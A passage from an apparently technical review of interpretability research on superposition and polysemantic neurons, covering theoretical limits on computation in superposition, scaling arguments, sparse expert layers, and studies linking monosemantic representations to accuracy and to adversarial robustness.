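Alternatively, each neuron can take a random subset of the features as input, add them up, subtract 1 and apply a ReLU. It then fires whenever at least two of those features are on. The readout computes whether features A and B are both on by averaging all the neurons whose subsets contain both.

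Suppose there are 10,000 neurons, each neuron reads each of the 1,000 features with a probability of 5%, and three features are on. About 25 neurons read both A and B. Their average activation is:

| Features that are on | Average of the neurons that read both A and B |
|---|---|
| A, B and one other | about 1.05 |
| A and two others | about 0.10 |
| Three others | less than 0.01 |

A cutoff at 0.5 gives the right answer in nearly every case, with a fiftieth of the neurons. Each neuron takes input from about 50 features, so it responds to about 1,200 different pairs and is extremely polysemantic.

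*Compressed Computation* (2025) states that reusing weights in this way requires far fewer active inputs than neurons. The number that can be active also depends on the construction. If 30 features were on in the example, including A but not B, the average would be about 1.45, and the readout would wrongly indicate that both A and B were on.

Hänni and colleagues prove that the number of neurons needed for the universal AND grows only as a power of log m, where m is the number of features. The guarantee is useful only for very large m, because the proof uses a width proportional to (ln m)⁸. For 1,000 features, that expression is about 5 million, ten times the number of pairs. The example shows that sharing can save neurons well before the guarantee becomes useful.

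In a deep network the input features overlap too, and errors can grow from layer to layer. Hänni and colleagues add layers that correct these errors. A network of width d can then carry out a computation with about d^1.5 features at each step, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a width of 10,000, that is about a million features.

### Why the limit is about d²

Adler and Shavit derive a limit on this sharing. They consider a network whose weights can be set to compute any list of N pairwise ANDs in a specified order. Different lists need different weights. N ANDs can appear in N! orders, so the weights must contain at least log₂(N!) bits, which is roughly N log₂ N.

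For a million ANDs, that comes to about 18.5 million bits. At 8 bits per weight, storing them takes about 2.3 million weights, the number in a square matrix with about 1,520 rows and columns. This count therefore rules out a single layer much narrower than 1,500 neurons, but it does not show that a million neurons are needed.

A layer of width d has about d² weights, and each feature takes up roughly log d bits. The layer can therefore compute at most about d²/log d features. Adler and Shavit prove a bound of this form even for networks that make mistakes on some inputs.

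They also construct a network that comes close to the limit. It computes N ANDs with about √N · log N neurons per layer and a constant number of layers. In the simplest version, each AND has its own random set of neurons. The network sends both inputs to that set, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, much like the single neuron in the obvious solution. The sets overlap, which causes errors, but averaging over each set reduces them and a cutoff removes the rest. Because the output is exact, such networks can be chained without errors building up. Inputs used in many ANDs need other techniques.

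Together, the two results imply that a dense layer of width d can compute about d² features, up to logarithmic factors, which is far fewer than the exponentially many it could store.

The universal AND doesn't break this limit, even though it makes every pair available with a few neurons. It is one fixed task, so the weights don't have to specify which pairs to compute. The readout also has its own weights for every pair, which don't count towards the layer's size.

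These results cover yes-or-no features, and Adler and Shavit's main construction allows only two active inputs. They can extend it to v active inputs, but the resources it needs grow with v · 2^v, which is 10,240 for ten active inputs. A passage of text could easily have more than ten active features, so the theory does not show that a language model can reach the d² limit.

The calculation also shows that a dense layer of clean neurons wastes capacity on connections it doesn't need. A neuron that computes one AND needs only two incoming connections, but in a dense layer it has d. A wide layer with one neuron per AND and two connections into each would need only about 2N incoming weights, and listing where they go would take roughly N log N bits, about the same as in the shared version. So clean neurons don't necessarily need many more nonzero weights. They take a lot of memory and computation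 when the hardware has to store and multiply all the zeros.

### Does overlap explain why wider models predict better?

As language models grow, their loss falls along a smooth curve. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, suggest that overlap between features produces much of this pattern. They trained toy networks like those of Elhage and colleagues, with up to 10,240 features and a hidden vector of m numbers, and controlled superposition by changing the weight decay. With positive decay, the networks represented only the most common features. Negative decay pushed each feature's vector towards length 1, so the networks represented nearly all of them.

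When a network uses little superposition, its loss comes from the features it doesn't represent and depends on how common they are. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss falls roughly as 1/m^(α−1), where m is the network's width. At α = 1.1, doubling the width would reduce the loss by only 7%.

With strong superposition, the loss comes from interference. Many directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of about 1/m, so an error proportional to that overlap halves when the width m doubles. The toy networks followed this rule for many frequency distributions, except when a few features were far more common than the rest. At the same width, networks with more superposition had a lower loss. This supports the third premise for storing features, though the networks didn't compute new ones.

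Token frequencies in real text have an α close to 1. If tokens are the relevant features, a model without superposition should barely improve with width. The exponent of 0.91 from the four families of open models is far higher than this predicts. Liu and colleagues estimate a similar exponent of 0.88 for DeepMind's Chinchilla models. Chinchilla's loss falls as the number of parameters to the power −0.35, and the number of parameters grows with width as m^2.52, which gives 0.35 × 2.52 = 0.88.

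An exponent near 1 does not prove that superposition is the cause. Larger models are usually deeper as well as wider, and Liu and colleagues can only suppose that the effect of depth follows a similar curve. They also mention an earlier theory in which the loss falls as 1/m because many parameters do the same task and their noise averages out, though they think it applies mainly to networks with spare capacity.

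The overlap measurements cover only the output matrix, not the MLP neurons. That matrix has more than 50,000 token directions in m dimensions, where m is at most a few thousand, so the directions have to overlap. Random directions would also have an average squared overlap of 1/m. Monosemantic neurons can write to a residual stream in which features overlap, so even if overlap fully explained the scaling curve, that wouldn't rule out monosemantic neurons.

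If Liu and colleagues are right, however, removing superposition from the residual stream would considerably reduce a model's performance. They propose encouraging superposition instead, so that smaller models can match larger ones.

### Does training find these solutions?

The fourth premise has some support from small networks. Adler and Shavit's technique gives each AND its own set of neurons. They report that their later study with Dan Alistarh found this technique in toy networks after ordinary training, but they say only that it may also appear in real networks.

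Hänni and colleagues cite a different kind of evidence, which they call weak. Small changes to GPT-2's activations often had little effect on its output, as one would expect if later layers corrected small errors. But a network could also be robust to such changes for reasons unrelated to superposition.

We also can't infer that a trained model would perform worse without mixed neurons just because it has them, since Jermyn and colleagues' networks mixed features even when they had two neurons per feature.

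### A task with few features

If superposition results from having too many features for the available dimensions, a network trained on a simple enough task shouldn't need it. *Superposition Is Not Necessary* (Yıldırım, 2026) tested a transformer that forecasts measurements such as weather, road traffic and electricity use. The model was a one-layer version of PatchTST, which cuts a series of measurements into short segments and treats them like tokens. It had 32 to 256 MLP neurons, depending on the data. On most benchmarks it came close to the published results of a three-layer version, but on two its squared error was 5 to 16% higher.

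Yıldırım trained sparse autoencoders with half, one and four times as many directions as the layer had neurons, and then ran the model on their reconstructions. If the neurons combined many hidden features, the largest autoencoder should recover features that the smallest one missed, and the forecasts should improve. But forecast error differed by only 0.214% on average between the smallest and largest autoencoders. Multiplying the activity of any of the ten most active directions by five also had little effect.

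The electricity data provide the clearest test because the model depended on its MLP activations. Setting them all to zero raised the error by 25 to 131%, while replacing them with the autoencoder's reconstructions raised it by about 2 to 3%, whatever the autoencoder's size. On several other benchmarks, setting the activations to zero changed the error by only a few percent. Even a poor reconstruction would do little harm there, so equal results provide little evidence about superposition.

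Yıldırım treats a large share of inactive directions in the biggest autoencoder as a sign that there were no further features to find. The abstract reports that large parts of the autoencoders were inactive, but this was true only for most of the traffic models. On the other benchmarks, no more than 7% of directions were inactive, which fits the paper's conclusion less well. The study also didn't examine single neurons, so they could still be polysemantic if the features are rotated away from the neuron axes.

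The experiment is good evidence against the general claim that every competitive transformer relies heavily on superposition in its MLP layer, but it provides little evidence about language. Simple linear models do well on these forecasting benchmarks, and one with about 10,000 parameters reportedly matches PatchTST. A task that such a small model can do well probably doesn't involve many features. Yıldırım also concludes that these benchmarks require much less of a network's representations than language does.

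### Three costs of clean neurons

In a language model, then, the case for mixing depends largely on the price of avoiding it. That price can mean three things:

- *Loss at fixed size* is how much worse the constrained network predicts than an ordinary one with the same number of parameters.
- *Parameters at fixed loss* is how much larger the constrained network has to be to predict equally well.
- *Compute at fixed loss* is how many more arithmetic operations it takes to train or run a constrained network that predicts equally well.

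Offsetting a small increase in loss can require a much larger network. A 1% increase takes about 30% more neurons to offset, according to the formula fitted to the Sparse Transformer. A model using SoLU without its added normalization performed like an ordinary model 30 to 50% smaller.

A model's parameter count can also be a poor guide to the compute it needs. Parity bottleneck models are about as large as dense models of similar ability but need 8 to 14 times the training compute. Models with sparse weights have few nonzero parameters but need 100 to 1,000 times the compute.

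### One neuron for every direction

A rough estimate shows why researchers have considered clean neurons impractical. Mack and colleagues cite a count of 34 million autoencoder features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic hasn't published the width of that model's layers, so suppose that one has 16,384 neurons. Giving each of the 34 million directions its own neuron would require a layer

34,000,000 / 16,384 ≈ 2,075

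times as wide. With a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, each neuron has 8,192 weights. The layer would grow from about 134 million weights to 279 billion, and a dense layer would need about 2,000 times the compute as well.

This count is a weak guide to how many neurons a clean model needs, because the researchers chose the number of directions in advance. If they had chosen one million, the same calculation would have given a factor of 61. Also, many of the 34 million directions were inactive. Using the 12 million features that Adler and Shavit cite for the same model reduces the factor to about 730.

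Even the number of active directions may be higher than the number of neurons needed, since one clean neuron could cover several closely related directions, like those for base64 text. A layer also doesn't have to compute every feature present at that point in the network, because earlier layers may have computed some of them. But the estimate could also be too low if the autoencoder missed most of the rare features.

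The theory of computation in superposition doesn't establish the number of features either. For a width of 16,384, d²/log₂ d is about 19 million, which is close to the counts from the autoencoders. But the theory leaves out constant factors and covers only simple combinations of sparse features, so the match may be a coincidence.

### Width without the computation

A wider layer doesn't need proportionally more compute if the network can choose a few neurons without calculating all of them. *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts* (Schug, 2026) shrinks each expert in a mixture of experts to a single neuron. For each token, a gating network picks eight neurons from a large pool, and the layer adds up their outputs, each multiplied by a gating weight. Several such pools work in parallel.

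The gating network calculates two lists of scores, and each neuron corresponds to one entry from each list, so the network doesn't have to score every neuron separately. Two lists of 1,000 scores are enough for a million neurons, and two lists of about 5,800 would be enough for 34 million. The computation needed to choose neurons therefore grows with the square root of the number of neurons, while the computation needed to run the chosen ones stays the same. In Schug's largest models, each token used less than 0.1% of the parameters in these layers.

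Schug compared the design with dense layers and two other mixtures of experts at equal training compute, using models of up to 4 billion parameters. The paper's abstract reports better predictions across the compute budgets, while the main text describes the results only as competitive. Either way, the extra neurons did not have to require extra compute. But the largest budget was 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, a tiny fraction of what leading language models use.

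The neurons are linear, but the layer as a whole is nonlinear because different inputs select different neurons. This selection acts on individual neurons, which gives their axes a special role even without a ReLU. Adding a ReLU to each neuron worsened perplexity from 18.2 to 21.1 in a model with 1.2 billion parameters.

Schug's method reduces the compute needed for a given width but not the memory, because the model still has to store the weights of every neuron, including those it rarely selects. In the estimate above, that would be 279 billion weights for one layer alone.

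It is also unclear whether the individual neurons in Schug's network are monosemantic. The interpretability tests used a four-layer model trained on TinyStories and examined which groups of neurons the gating network selects together. Tokens with related roles often used similar groups. For "dog", for example, the most similar groups in other stories included ones selected for other animals, but for "wore", the closest groups had no apparent connection to it. These results are about combinations of neurons rather than individual neurons, much as routing paths are about combinations of experts.

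A single neuron in such a group could still have several meanings. Its output can be positive or negative, so two features could share it by using opposite signs. Many neurons also share each gating score (1,000 in a pool of one million), so the network can't select neurons fully independently. Researchers could test whether adding neurons with little extra compute reduces polysemanticity by training these layers with pools of different sizes. They could then score random neurons across their full range, treating positive and negative outputs separately.

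## Do monosemantic representations make networks more robust or more accurate?

Monosemantic neurons would be easier to justify if they also improved a network's predictions, but three studies from 2024 disagree about whether they do. One reports that networks perform better when training suppresses monosemantic neurons. Another reports that language models follow human preferences better when training encourages them, and the third reports that monosemantic representations are more robust to wrong labels and noisy images. All three changed training in ways that affected more than the number of meanings per neuron. Other studies link superposition to small input changes that fool a network.

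### Suppressing neurons that stand out

Wang, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Emergence*, propose that large models perform well partly because they have fewer monosemantic neurons. They switched off a neuron that responds to French in each of three language models, with 70 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. This raised the loss mainly on French text, and raised it less in the larger models. The result fits their hypothesis, but a larger model may instead have several neurons for French, each as monosemantic as the one they switched off.

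To go beyond a comparison of three models, they trained networks to rely less on such neurons. They couldn't label everything a neuron responds to during training, so they used a score that needs no labels:

φ = (z − z̄)² / S²

Here z is the neuron's activation on the current input, and z̄ and S² are the mean and variance of its earlier activations. A neuron with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 that reaches 7 has a score of 9. The reasoning is that a monosemantic neuron stays near its mean on most inputs and moves far from it when its one feature appears.

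The obvious way to suppress a high-scoring neuron is to replace its activation with the mean. Later layers then learn to use other neurons, because this one no longer tells them anything. But the earlier layers, which produce the activation, learn either nothing or the opposite of what Wang and colleagues want. Suppose the activation is 7, the mean is 1, and the later layers would predict better if they received more than 1:

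| Method | Value the later layers receive | Effect of training on the activation |
|---|---|---|
| Replace it with a constant | 1 | None, because a constant has no gradient |
| Add a constant of −6 | 7 − 6 = 1 | Rises, for example to 8, so that the later layers receive 2 |
| Reverse Deactivation | −7 + 8 = 1 | Falls, for example to 6, so that the later layers receive 2 |

Wang and colleagues' own method, *Reverse Deactivation*, flips the sign of the activation before adding a constant, so the same pressure from the later layers now moves the activation towards its mean. They prove that this works if the learning rate is small enough and the loss grows steadily as the replacement moves away from the original activation. They use the method only during training.

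The method was applied to BERT, a language model from 2018, to three sizes of an image classifier, and to a network that forecasts rainfall from radar images. The basic version suppresses only the highest-scoring neuron. The tuned version uses the best of 25 settings, which vary how many neurons are suppressed and how strongly.

| Task | Original | Basic version | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
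| Language: average score on the GLUE tests | 79.6 | 80.2 | 80.5 |
| Images: average accuracy over three model sizes | 83.1 | 83.2 | 83.3 |
| Rainfall: weighted squared error (lower is better) | 309.96 | 309.94 | 298.16 |

These gains are small. The tuned version's improvements had p-values of 0.02 for language, 0.07 for images and 0.06 for rainfall. The BERT baseline comes from the original BERT paper rather than a new run, so differences in setup may explain part of the language gain.

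The two simpler methods also hide the neuron's activation from later layers, so comparing them with Reverse Deactivation helps show where the gains come from. On language they scored 79.6 and 79.8, so reversing the gradient seems to have added about half a point. On images, one of them scored within 0.1 points of basic Reverse Deactivation at every model size. Much of the small gain on images could therefore come from hiding strong activations. This resembles *dropout*, a common technique that switches off random neurons during training so that a network doesn't depend on any one of them. Applying Reverse Deactivation to random neurons would show whether the choice of neuron matters.

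Wang and colleagues expect a larger benefit if the method is used from the start of training, and they tested this on the rainfall task. Using it for the first 20,000 steps and then training normally for 2,000 more reduced the squared error by 1.3%. They estimated that training a 7-billion-parameter language model this way would cost over $450,000, which they couldn't afford.

### Making activations less alike

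Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, dispute the link between model size and monosemanticity. They used a measure from Gurnee and colleagues (2023) that multiplies a neuron's bias by the length of its incoming weight vector. In a simplified case, the product is 0 when four features share two dimensions and −1 when six do, so they treat a higher product as a sign of monosemanticity. They found no consistent trend with size in either the Pythia or GPT-2 family. For example, Pythia's 410-million-parameter model scored higher than its 6.9-billion one, but its 1-billion model scored lower than its 1.4-billion one.

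This undermines the claim that larger models have fewer monosemantic neurons, but the measure is doubtful. In Jermyn and colleagues' toy networks, monosemantic neurons had negative biases and polysemantic ones had positive biases, so the measure would rank them in the wrong order. Herbst and colleagues found that neurons in recent mixture-of-experts models look more monosemantic than those in dense models, which is better evidence against a fixed link between a model's ability and polysemanticity.

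Yan and colleagues then looked at changes within a single model using *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. To track its effect, they measured *decorrelation*, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the activations that two different inputs produce in an MLP layer. Decorrelation is 0 when the activations point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles.

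DPO raised decorrelation in Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta. Yan and colleagues took this as a sign that preference training makes neurons more monosemantic, and they tried to strengthen the effect by adding a term to the loss:

L_dec = ‖zzᵀ − I‖²

Each row of z is one input's activation vector, rescaled to length 1, and I is the identity matrix. The entries of zzᵀ are then cosine similarities, so the term adds up the squared similarities between different inputs. Two inputs with a similarity of 0.8 contribute 2 × 0.64 = 1.28, and two with a similarity of 0.2 contribute 0.08. The researchers gave the term a weight of 0.0001 and applied it in one layer.

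They tested the method on toxic prompts, on reframing negative thoughts, and on *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. GPT-3.5 judged whether each answer met the criteria. Averaged over the three tests, the percentages of acceptable answers were:

| Model | DPO | DPO with an L1 penalty | DPO with decorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 33.6 | 37.0 | 43.8 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 55.8 | 52.6 | 64.3 |
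| Llama-3-8B-instruct | 49.2 | 50.9 | 53.0 |

The gain over DPO was 8 to 10 percentage points for the Llama 2 models and about 4 for Llama 3. The L1 penalty, which directly encourages sparse activations, helped much less on average, so a general push towards sparsity probably doesn't explain the gain. But the results depended heavily on the layer chosen for the decorrelation term, and plain DPO has no such setting to tune.

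Yan and colleagues attribute the benefit partly to less overfitting. DPO can keep lowering the loss by widening the gap between preferred and rejected answers, especially when there are few examples, and the model may then rely on superficial differences between the answers. A loss term that keeps activations varied could limit this overfitting whether or not it makes individual neurons more monosemantic.

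### Do these scores measure monosemanticity?

Wang and colleagues' score measures how unusual an activation is. If a neuron is either on or off and fires on a fraction p of inputs, its score when it fires is (1 − p)/p. A neuron that fires on 1% of inputs scores 99, whether that 1% is all Korean text or half Korean text and half HTTP requests. A monosemantic neuron for a very common feature would score low. Suppressing high-scoring neurons therefore suppresses rare, strong activations, some of which belong to polysemantic neurons.

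Decorrelation has a different problem, which is that it depends only on the angles between activation vectors. In Shi and colleagues' example, rotating two perpendicular features by 45 degrees turns two monosemantic neurons into mixed ones, but the decorrelation stays at 1. Monosemantic neurons can also produce low decorrelation. For example, if two French texts both activate a neuron for French and each activates a different second neuron, giving (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), their decorrelation is only 0.5.

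Yan and colleagues justify their measure with a linear model in which monosemantic neurons produce uncorrelated activations. But uncorrelated activations don't imply monosemantic neurons, as the rotated example shows. They also report that the regularizer increased the variance across a layer's dimensions, which they read as greater sparsity. The strongest dimensions in the last layer promoted related words such as "killed", "destroyed" and "injured". This is some evidence of more specialized units, but they didn't test what those dimensions respond to over their full range.

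The two studies therefore don't contradict each other on the value of monosemantic neurons, because neither measured how many unrelated features a neuron responds to. A network could both depend less on single strong activations, as Wang and colleagues want, and produce more distinct activations for different texts, as Yan and colleagues want.

### Wrong labels, few examples and shifted data

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Interpretability*, compared representations that differ more clearly in how polysemantic their units are. They trained an image network, ResNet-18, with *contrastive learning*, which makes the output vectors similar for two altered copies of the same image and dissimilar for different images. They then obtained more monosemantic units in two ways. *Non-negative contrastive learning* applies a ReLU to the output vectors during training. This makes the vectors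 sparse, and most units then respond mainly to images from one class. The other method trains a sparse autoencoder on the output of the network trained with ordinary contrastive learning, with 256 units active at a time.

The researchers froze each representation and trained a linear classifier on it, using labels of which some were deliberately wrong. They then measured accuracy on correctly labelled images. On a set with 100 classes, the results were:

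| Share of wrong labels | Ordinary | Sparse autoencoder | Non-negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.8% | 66.2% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 56.4% | 59.7% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 34.4% | 45.9% | 48.1% |

A classifier can still learn when 90% of its training labels are wrong, because the errors are spread over 99 classes. Within each class, the correct label appears on 10% of the images and each wrong label on only about 0.9%. The more monosemantic representations were slightly less accurate when all labels were correct and up to 13.7 points more accurate when some were wrong. On a second dataset, the largest gain was 9.2 points, but the non-negative version lost 1.7 points when all labels were correct.

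The cleaner representations also did better on images with random noise, and on sketches and restyled pictures of the same objects. The researchers also continued training the whole network on labelled images, with or without a ReLU on the representation. With 10% of the labelled images, the ReLU version was 3.9 points more accurate on new images but less accurate on the images it had trained on.

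Any method that limits overfitting can produce that last pattern, so it doesn't show that monosemanticity was the cause. Both ways of producing monosemantic units also make the representation sparser or restrict it to non-negative values. A useful control would be an equally sparse representation whose units mix unrelated classes.

Rotating the non-negative representation would be a more direct test. If a linear classifier starts with zero weights and learns by plain gradient descent, rotating its inputs doesn't change its predictions, because the weights rotate with them. Its accuracy therefore depends on how the images' vectors are arranged relative to one another, not on whether features line up with single units. Non-negative training may both improve that arrangement and produce monosemantic units. A classifier trained with Adam could do better on the original axes, because Adam scales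 the updates for each coordinate separately.

Zhang and colleagues also found that, when 90% of the labels were wrong, correctly classified images tended to activate purer units than misclassified images did. This is a correlation within one network. Some classes may be easier to recognize, which would produce both purer units and fewer mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues' theoretical argument is weaker than their experiments. They consider two feature values, x₁ and x₂, and a label that indicates whether x₁ is larger. A clean unit carries x₁, and a mixed one carries x₁ − x₂. They score each unit by dividing the distance between the two classes' means by the product of their standard deviations. The mixed unit scores higher when the labels are correct, but the clean one scores higher when at least a quarter are wrong. With 40% wrong labels, the clean unit scores 0.77 and the mixed one 0.72.

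But the criterion depends on the scale of the unit. Halving the mixed unit's activations doubles the score to 1.44 without changing what a classifier can learn from them. The mixed unit also determines the label completely, since the label depends only on whether x₁ − x₂ is positive. Zero remains the best threshold as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong. The argument therefore doesn't explain why the clean representations did better in the experiments.

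Zhang and colleagues extended the idea to language models by changing *LoRA*, a method that leaves a model's weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. Their version, MonoLoRA, inserts ReLUs into the addition. When they trained Llama-2-7B-chat to classify the sentiment of film reviews, accuracy was 94.8%, compared with 92.8% for ordinary LoRA. The score on an automated safety test, where lower is better, was 3.5, compared with 7.9 for ordinary LoRA. On a set of general instructions, the safety scores were nearly equal, at 6.0 and 6.1. The researchers measured how many activations in the addition were zero, but not what the nonzero ones responded to. The last ReLU also prevents the addition from lowering a layer's outputs, and this restriction alone may help preserve the model's earlier behavior.

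### How overlap can help an attacker

Random noise is a mild test because its effects partly cancel out. An *adversarial example* is an input changed slightly to cause an error, such as an image that looks unchanged to a person but that a network misclassifies. Superposition may be one reason these small changes work, because an attacker can change many overlapping features slightly so that their interference adds up.

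In the toy network that compresses and restores a list of features, we can calculate the size of this effect. Suppose all feature directions have length 1. Before the final offset and ReLU, a change δᵢ in each feature i shifts the reading of feature j by Σᵢ δᵢ(wᵢ · wⱼ). If the changes have a combined length of 1, the largest possible shift is

√(Σᵢ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²) = 1/√Cⱼ

where Cⱼ is the capacity of feature j as Scherlis and colleagues define it. An attacker can shift the reading of a feature that has a dimension to itself by at most 1, but can shift one that has a quarter of a dimension by 2.

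In 2022, Elhage and colleagues measured how vulnerable trained toy networks were to adversarial examples. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. They inferred that making a network robust would require giving up superposition, so it would represent fewer features and perform worse. They also acknowledged compelling explanations of adversarial examples that don't involve superposition.

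The toy result did not show whether superposition affects robustness or robustness affects superposition. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested both directions with 100 features in 20 dimensions. When they made the features sparser, superposition and vulnerability generally increased together. *Adversarial training*, which adds attacked examples to the training data, made the networks more robust and, at the same sparsity, reduced the number of features per dimension. In a pair of networks they examined closely, average interference was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the robust one.

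The second experiment is more convincing, because the first changed sparsity, which also changes the data on which the networks are tested. However, the amount of superposition didn't fully determine vulnerability. The way features overlapped also mattered. Vulnerability dropped when features formed pairs with opposite directions, which makes sense because the ReLU removes the false reading of one member of a pair when only the other is present. The adversarially trained networks were also often more robust than their level of superposition would suggest.

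Gorton and Lewis also examined ResNet-18 networks that other researchers had trained against attacks of different sizes. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks better with the same number of active units. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as less superposition and say they can't think of another explanation. But the robust networks' activations may vary along fewer directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct even if features didn't overlap in the less robust networks. The experiment also can't show that superposition makes real networks vulnerable, because it changed robustness, and Gorton and Lewis had no method for changing superposition directly in these networks.

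### Predicting the attack

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) uses a classification task for which the best attack can be predicted. Each input contains evidence for several classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. A linear network has to compress the input into fewer dimensions than there are classes. If the network reads class c along direction w_c, the best way to change its answer from j to k is to change each input component in proportion to the overlap between that component's direction and w_k − w_j.

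For example, suppose four classes share two dimensions, with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). If the evidence is (0.8, 0.4, 0.2, 0.3), the hidden vector is (0.6, 0.1) and the network correctly chooses the first class. The best attack towards the second class lowers the first and fourth inputs and raises the second and third, all by the same amount. With changes of 0.13, the evidence becomes (0.67, 0.53, 0.33, 0.17). The first class still has the most evidence, but the hidden vector is now (0.34, 0.36), so the network chooses the second. This couldn't happen if each class had its own dimension, because the network would read the evidence for every class exactly.

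When Stevinson and colleagues used a standard algorithm to search for attacks, the attacks it found closely matched the predicted ones. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.97 with six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with about 0 for random changes. The method partly guarantees this agreement, because the algorithm follows the gradient, and in a linear network the gradient of the difference between two classes' scores is the predicted attack.

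Their results on transfer are more informative. Attacks designed for one network often fool another, and superposition could explain this if both networks arrange their features in similar ways. As the researchers made these arrangements more similar, the share of attacks that transferred rose from 5% to 98%. They also trained image classifiers with a narrow layer before the output and report that successful attacks had the structure their theory predicts.

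Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. They also discuss another explanation, from Ilyas and colleagues (2019), that training images contain patterns that predict the label but mean nothing to people. A network that relied on such a pattern would be open to attack even if every feature had its own neuron, because an attacker could change the pattern without visibly changing the object.

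Monosemantic neurons therefore wouldn't guarantee robustness, or even remove the weakness that comes from superposition if features still overlapped elsewhere. The Sparse Transformer's neurons are fairly monosemantic, but an attacker might still exploit the overlaps between their output vectors in the residual stream. Attacking this model and the dense model with the same loss would test whether more monosemantic neurons give any protection.
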